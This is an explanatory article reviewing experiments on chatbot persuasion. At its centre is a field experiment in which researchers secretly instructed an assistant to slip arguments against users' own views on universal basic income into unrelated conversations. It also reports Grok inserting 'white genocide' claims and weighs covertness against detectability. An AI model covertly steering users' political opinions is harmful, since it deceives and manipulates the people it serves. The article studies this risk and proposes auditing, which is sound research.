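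A company with millions of users could tell its assistant to slip an opinion into ordinary conversations, without having to recruit listeners. Something like this happened openly in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to test what effect a more discreet version would have.

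Researchers built an assistant to resemble ChatGPT and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 signed up to use it. The assistant ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

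The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the person's own position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The assistant could do this by adding a sentence or two when a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, automation or similar subjects. The other 1,738 people used the same assistant without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these to have one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their position, as part of the closing survey eight weeks later. Of those 632, 514 took the survey.

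Velez and colleagues chose basic income because opinions about it should have been easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas, and it relates to many everyday worries about work and money. About 81% of each group answered the closing questions, so dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
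|---|---|---|
| Effect on three questions about basic income | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The overt conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval that starts almost exactly there. It is statistically significant (p = 0.025) only because the researchers had planned to test for movement in one direction.

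In seven weekly surveys during the treatment period, participants answered one of the three questions. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was significant. They did not trend upward, as they should have if the influence had built up. However, the weekly estimates are too imprecise to rule out slow growth toward 0.034 SD. There was also little influence to accumulate in the first five weeks, because two-thirds of the covert group had not yet seen basic income mentioned.

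### Why the covert arguments did so little

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject. When that didn't happen, they added an economic story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on its home page. They made these changes for all three groups, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of basic income. Without the additions, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

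Even then, the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Some mentions were vague, especially when the assistant was supposed to argue against the policy, because it often began by acknowledging its benefits. Among people who answered the closing survey, the instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who had encountered the intended argument at least once.

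That figure makes it possible to estimate the effect on the people whom the argument reached. If the instruction did nothing to everyone else, all of the 0.034 SD came from about half of the group:

effect on those who met the argument = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

If rarity had been the only problem, these people would have moved as far as those who had the overt conversation, and the covert group's average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. The roughly tenfold gap between the groups therefore combines a factor of two from not reaching everyone and a factor of about five from the weaker effect on those who were reached. The factor of five is uncertain because the estimated effect on these people, 0.07 SD, has an interval from zero to 0.14.

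The effect was weak partly because the covert argument was so short. When the assistant raised basic income, it typically wrote 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. This fits the earlier finding that persuasion increases with the amount of information. Participants in the covert conversations were also thinking about something else. A person who has asked how to fill in a tax form may skim a closing remark about cash payments, whereas in the overt conversation there was nothing else to read.

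Forgetting may be another reason. Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect within minutes, but someone in the covert group might have met the argument weeks before the survey. They therefore looked separately at people who had recently written something that gave the assistant an opening to raise basic income:

| Last opening before the closing survey | Effect of assignment to the covert group |
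|---|---|
| Same day | 0.12 SD |
| Within 24 hours | 0.10 SD |
| Within seven days | 0.06 SD |
| Everyone, with or without an opening | 0.034 SD |

Among the 24% of respondents who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the same division as before gives an effect of 0.14 SD on those who encountered the argument, about two-fifths of the overt effect. We would expect this if the covert arguments worked briefly and then faded.

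The researchers warn against treating these figures as causal, because the groups depend on what people did after the treatment began. Someone who asked about money the day before the survey may use the assistant more, or care more about economics, than someone who last asked a month earlier. Either difference could make her easier to persuade, regardless of how recently she saw the argument. The assistant's remarks could also have affected which subjects people raised, although the covert group and the others had about the same number of openings (18 per person). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the pattern needs a test in which software randomly chooses when each person sees the argument.

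The researchers had planned another test of repetition. From participants' conversations in the first four weeks, they predicted how many openings for persuasion each person would provide. The third with the highest predictions went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but their views moved no further. This is weak evidence against a build-up, because the groups differed by only 1.09 conversations. If the effect were strictly proportional to the number of persuasive conversations, that difference would add only about 0.03 SD. This is slightly less than the margin of error for the full sample, and a comparison between thirds is even less precise.

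### What users noticed

Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it, both by 0.11 SD. But their trust in the assistant did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as other participants. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave participants a reason to continue that ordinary customers wouldn't have.

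After the overt conversation, people were 1.55 SD more likely to say the chatbot had been trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn. On these figures, the covert approach produced about 8% as much suspicion as the overt one and 9% as much persuasion. Hiding the argument reduced both by roughly the same proportion, so a company that made its assistant argue longer or more often would probably lose much of the secrecy.

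Velez and colleagues also tested this trade-off with a reward model trained to predict which replies users prefer. They took 437 opening messages that had led the assistant to mention basic income, generated a second reply to each under the overt instruction, and scored both replies with the model. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. These scores are predictions, not users' opinions, but they are consistent with what participants said.

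### The social-media pilot

In a smaller test during the first four weeks, the researchers made sure the subject came up by paying participants to talk with the assistant about social media. For nine days in July, they gave the assistant one of two hidden instructions at random, either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The persuasion was still covert because participants didn't know about the instruction.

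The one-sided instruction moved people by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, about five times the covert effect on basic income. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD, and the researchers kept asking the same questions until the end of September:

| Time since the first measurement | Effect |
|---|---|
| First measurement | 0.17 SD |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 SD |
| 5 weeks | 0.06 SD |
| 6 weeks | 0.07 SD |
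| 7 weeks | 0.08 SD |
| 8 weeks | 0.06 SD |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03 SD |

Few studies of persuasion by chatbots have measured an effect this many times. About 60% of the effect remained after three weeks and about 16% after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant. Somewhat different people answered each survey, so these percentages are not strictly the share of the effect that was retained. Each estimate could also easily be off by 0.08 SD, so the apparent recovery at seven weeks is not evidence of a real one. All the figures are consistent with either a steady loss of about 17% a week or a fast drop followed by a slow decline.

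The pilot also helps show whether people in the main experiment forgot the covert arguments or found them weak to begin with. The social-media effect faded by 40% in three weeks. If every covert argument about basic income had faded as much before the closing survey, the original effect on people who encountered the argument would have been about 0.11 SD, still less than a third of the overt effect. Much of the exposure came in the last three weeks, after the changes to the platform, so fading is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the covert and overt effects.

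### What the field experiment left out

The researchers had planned a second closing survey four weeks after the first, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. That made sense for the covert group, which had little effect to track, but it means nobody knows how long the overt conversation's much larger effect lasted. If it faded as quickly as the effects in the 2025 British experiments, where roughly 40% remained after a month, it would have dropped to about 0.14 SD. That would still be four times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, down from ten times.

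The overt conversation also took place with an unfamiliar chatbot inside a survey, so the experiment doesn't test whether people are easier to persuade when an assistant they have used for months argues with them openly. If familiarity makes arguments more convincing, its effect should be largest in that situation.

Other features of the study may have made the covert effect larger or smaller than it would be elsewhere. The study covered one issue, on which opinions should be easy to move, and the payments and economic prompts created more openings than ordinary use would. An assistant would have had far fewer chances to influence opinions on abortion, which came up in 0.04% of conversations, or immigration, which came up in 0.3%. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the model to be more persuasive or steer its web searches toward one-sided sources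 in the main experiment, as a company could.

Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited signed up, and those who stayed were more Democratic and more politically active than voters in general. They had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information. All had to answer a question about basic income every week, which may have led them to settle on an opinion early. A passing remark from the assistant would then be less likely to change it.

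### Other experiments with repeated use

The idea that influence accumulates depends partly on trust, and people seem to warm to a chatbot they use repeatedly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who asked a language model for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the model had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile of the person based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about them.

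With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and reported being more willing to take its advice. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session, with no significant difference between the versions. Participants were initially less willing to take advice from the personalised versions, possibly because they found it intrusive that an unfamiliar chatbot seemed to have information about them. Willingness then rose by about 0.08 points a session with the version that had no information about the person and by about 0.13 with the one that had a profile, so the difference had narrowed by the last day.

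These results support only one step in the argument for a build-up. Akbulut and colleagues measured what people thought of the chatbot and its advice, not whether it changed their opinions on anything else. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and the topic changed every day, so some of the rise may have had other causes. In the basic-income experiment, trust in the assistant also rose over the first four weeks, but the covert arguments still had little effect. The effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted the assistant more (0.060 SD compared with 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

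*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data closer to repeated persuasion. In the spring of 2025, 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week for four weeks about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same topic and model throughout, and every conversation had ten turns. The models had instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and not to let them change the subject. After each session, participants rated on a scale up to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments.

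Other researchers can use these 3,080 conversations to study how people's arguments develop from week to week, but the design makes it hard to measure a cumulative effect. Participants reported only how much they felt they had changed. Someone who reports a change of 20 in each of four weeks might have moved steadily in one direction, or drifted back between sessions and moved the same distance again. The study had no control group, and of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions.

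Repetition can also reduce a chatbot's influence. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had people take a ten-question quiz while a chat partner tried to influence their answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn money by being persuasive. For each question, the software randomly told the partner to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a person. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a person.

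Claude became less persuasive over the quiz's ten questions, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, all in one sitting, so people had many reasons to stop believing it. They would have far fewer with an assistant that is right about recipes and spreadsheets for weeks and slants only its occasional remarks on one policy. The quiz shows that repeated attempts don't necessarily increase influence, but it is a poor guide to how quickly people would lose trust in an assistant they find useful.

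### Do experiments overstate influence outside the survey?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold. Much of the evidence in this section supports this. When people could choose whether to talk, fewer than one in a hundred did, and an assistant that waited for an opportunity seldom got one.

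In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects in the 2026 midterm elections and finds none. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters texted. An hour is a demanding standard, though, since the conversations in most experiments took about ten minutes. The low reply rate is better evidence that engagement is a bottleneck than the number who stayed for an hour.

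The election results are weaker evidence. Tadepalli points out that Republican groups did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But an advertisement made with AI is a fixed message, so we can learn little from it about conversations with chatbots. An effect of one point also couldn't be detected in results that differed from the polls by four. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a conclusion similar to Tadepalli's but more cautious. He thinks that AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world, and that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are.

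Experiments may instead understate the risk because they leave out long relationships. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people grow to trust them and become attached to them. The rise in trust over five days fits this expectation, but eight weeks of covert argument did not produce the expected increase in persuasion. They could still be right about relationships that last years, or about companion chatbots that people confide in, but no one has tested either in this way.

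People sometimes ask chatbots for political advice, which is a better reason for concern. Velez and colleagues suggest that those who bring up politics with a chatbot are mostly the politically engaged, whose views are hard to change. That is plausible for a presidential race, but even an engaged voter may have no opinion about a candidate for county judge. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A voter who asks about such a contest wants an answer, so she already gives the conversation the attention that the covert arguments lacked. She may also vote the same week, which leaves little time for the effect to fade.

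Covert persuasion could change more votes than overt persuasion, even though it is less persuasive, because it can reach more people. If 0.9% of those who see a campaign's advertisement for an openly persuasive chatbot talk with it, and each conversation has the 21 pp effect on votes found in the closing survey, the effect across everyone who saw the advertisement is about 0.2 pp. The covert assistant's users had already come to it for other reasons, so its estimated effect of 1 pp applies to all of them.

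The true effect may be zero rather than the estimated 1 pp, and paid participants probably gave the assistant more openings than ordinary users would. But if the estimate is roughly right, a company with 50 million users who vote could shift 500,000 votes on a proposal like basic income, enough to decide a close contest. Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors could detect such an effort by regularly asking an assistant the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political. An auditor with ten thousand replies would notice the remark that appears in 3.4% of conversations more easily than a user who sees it once or twice.
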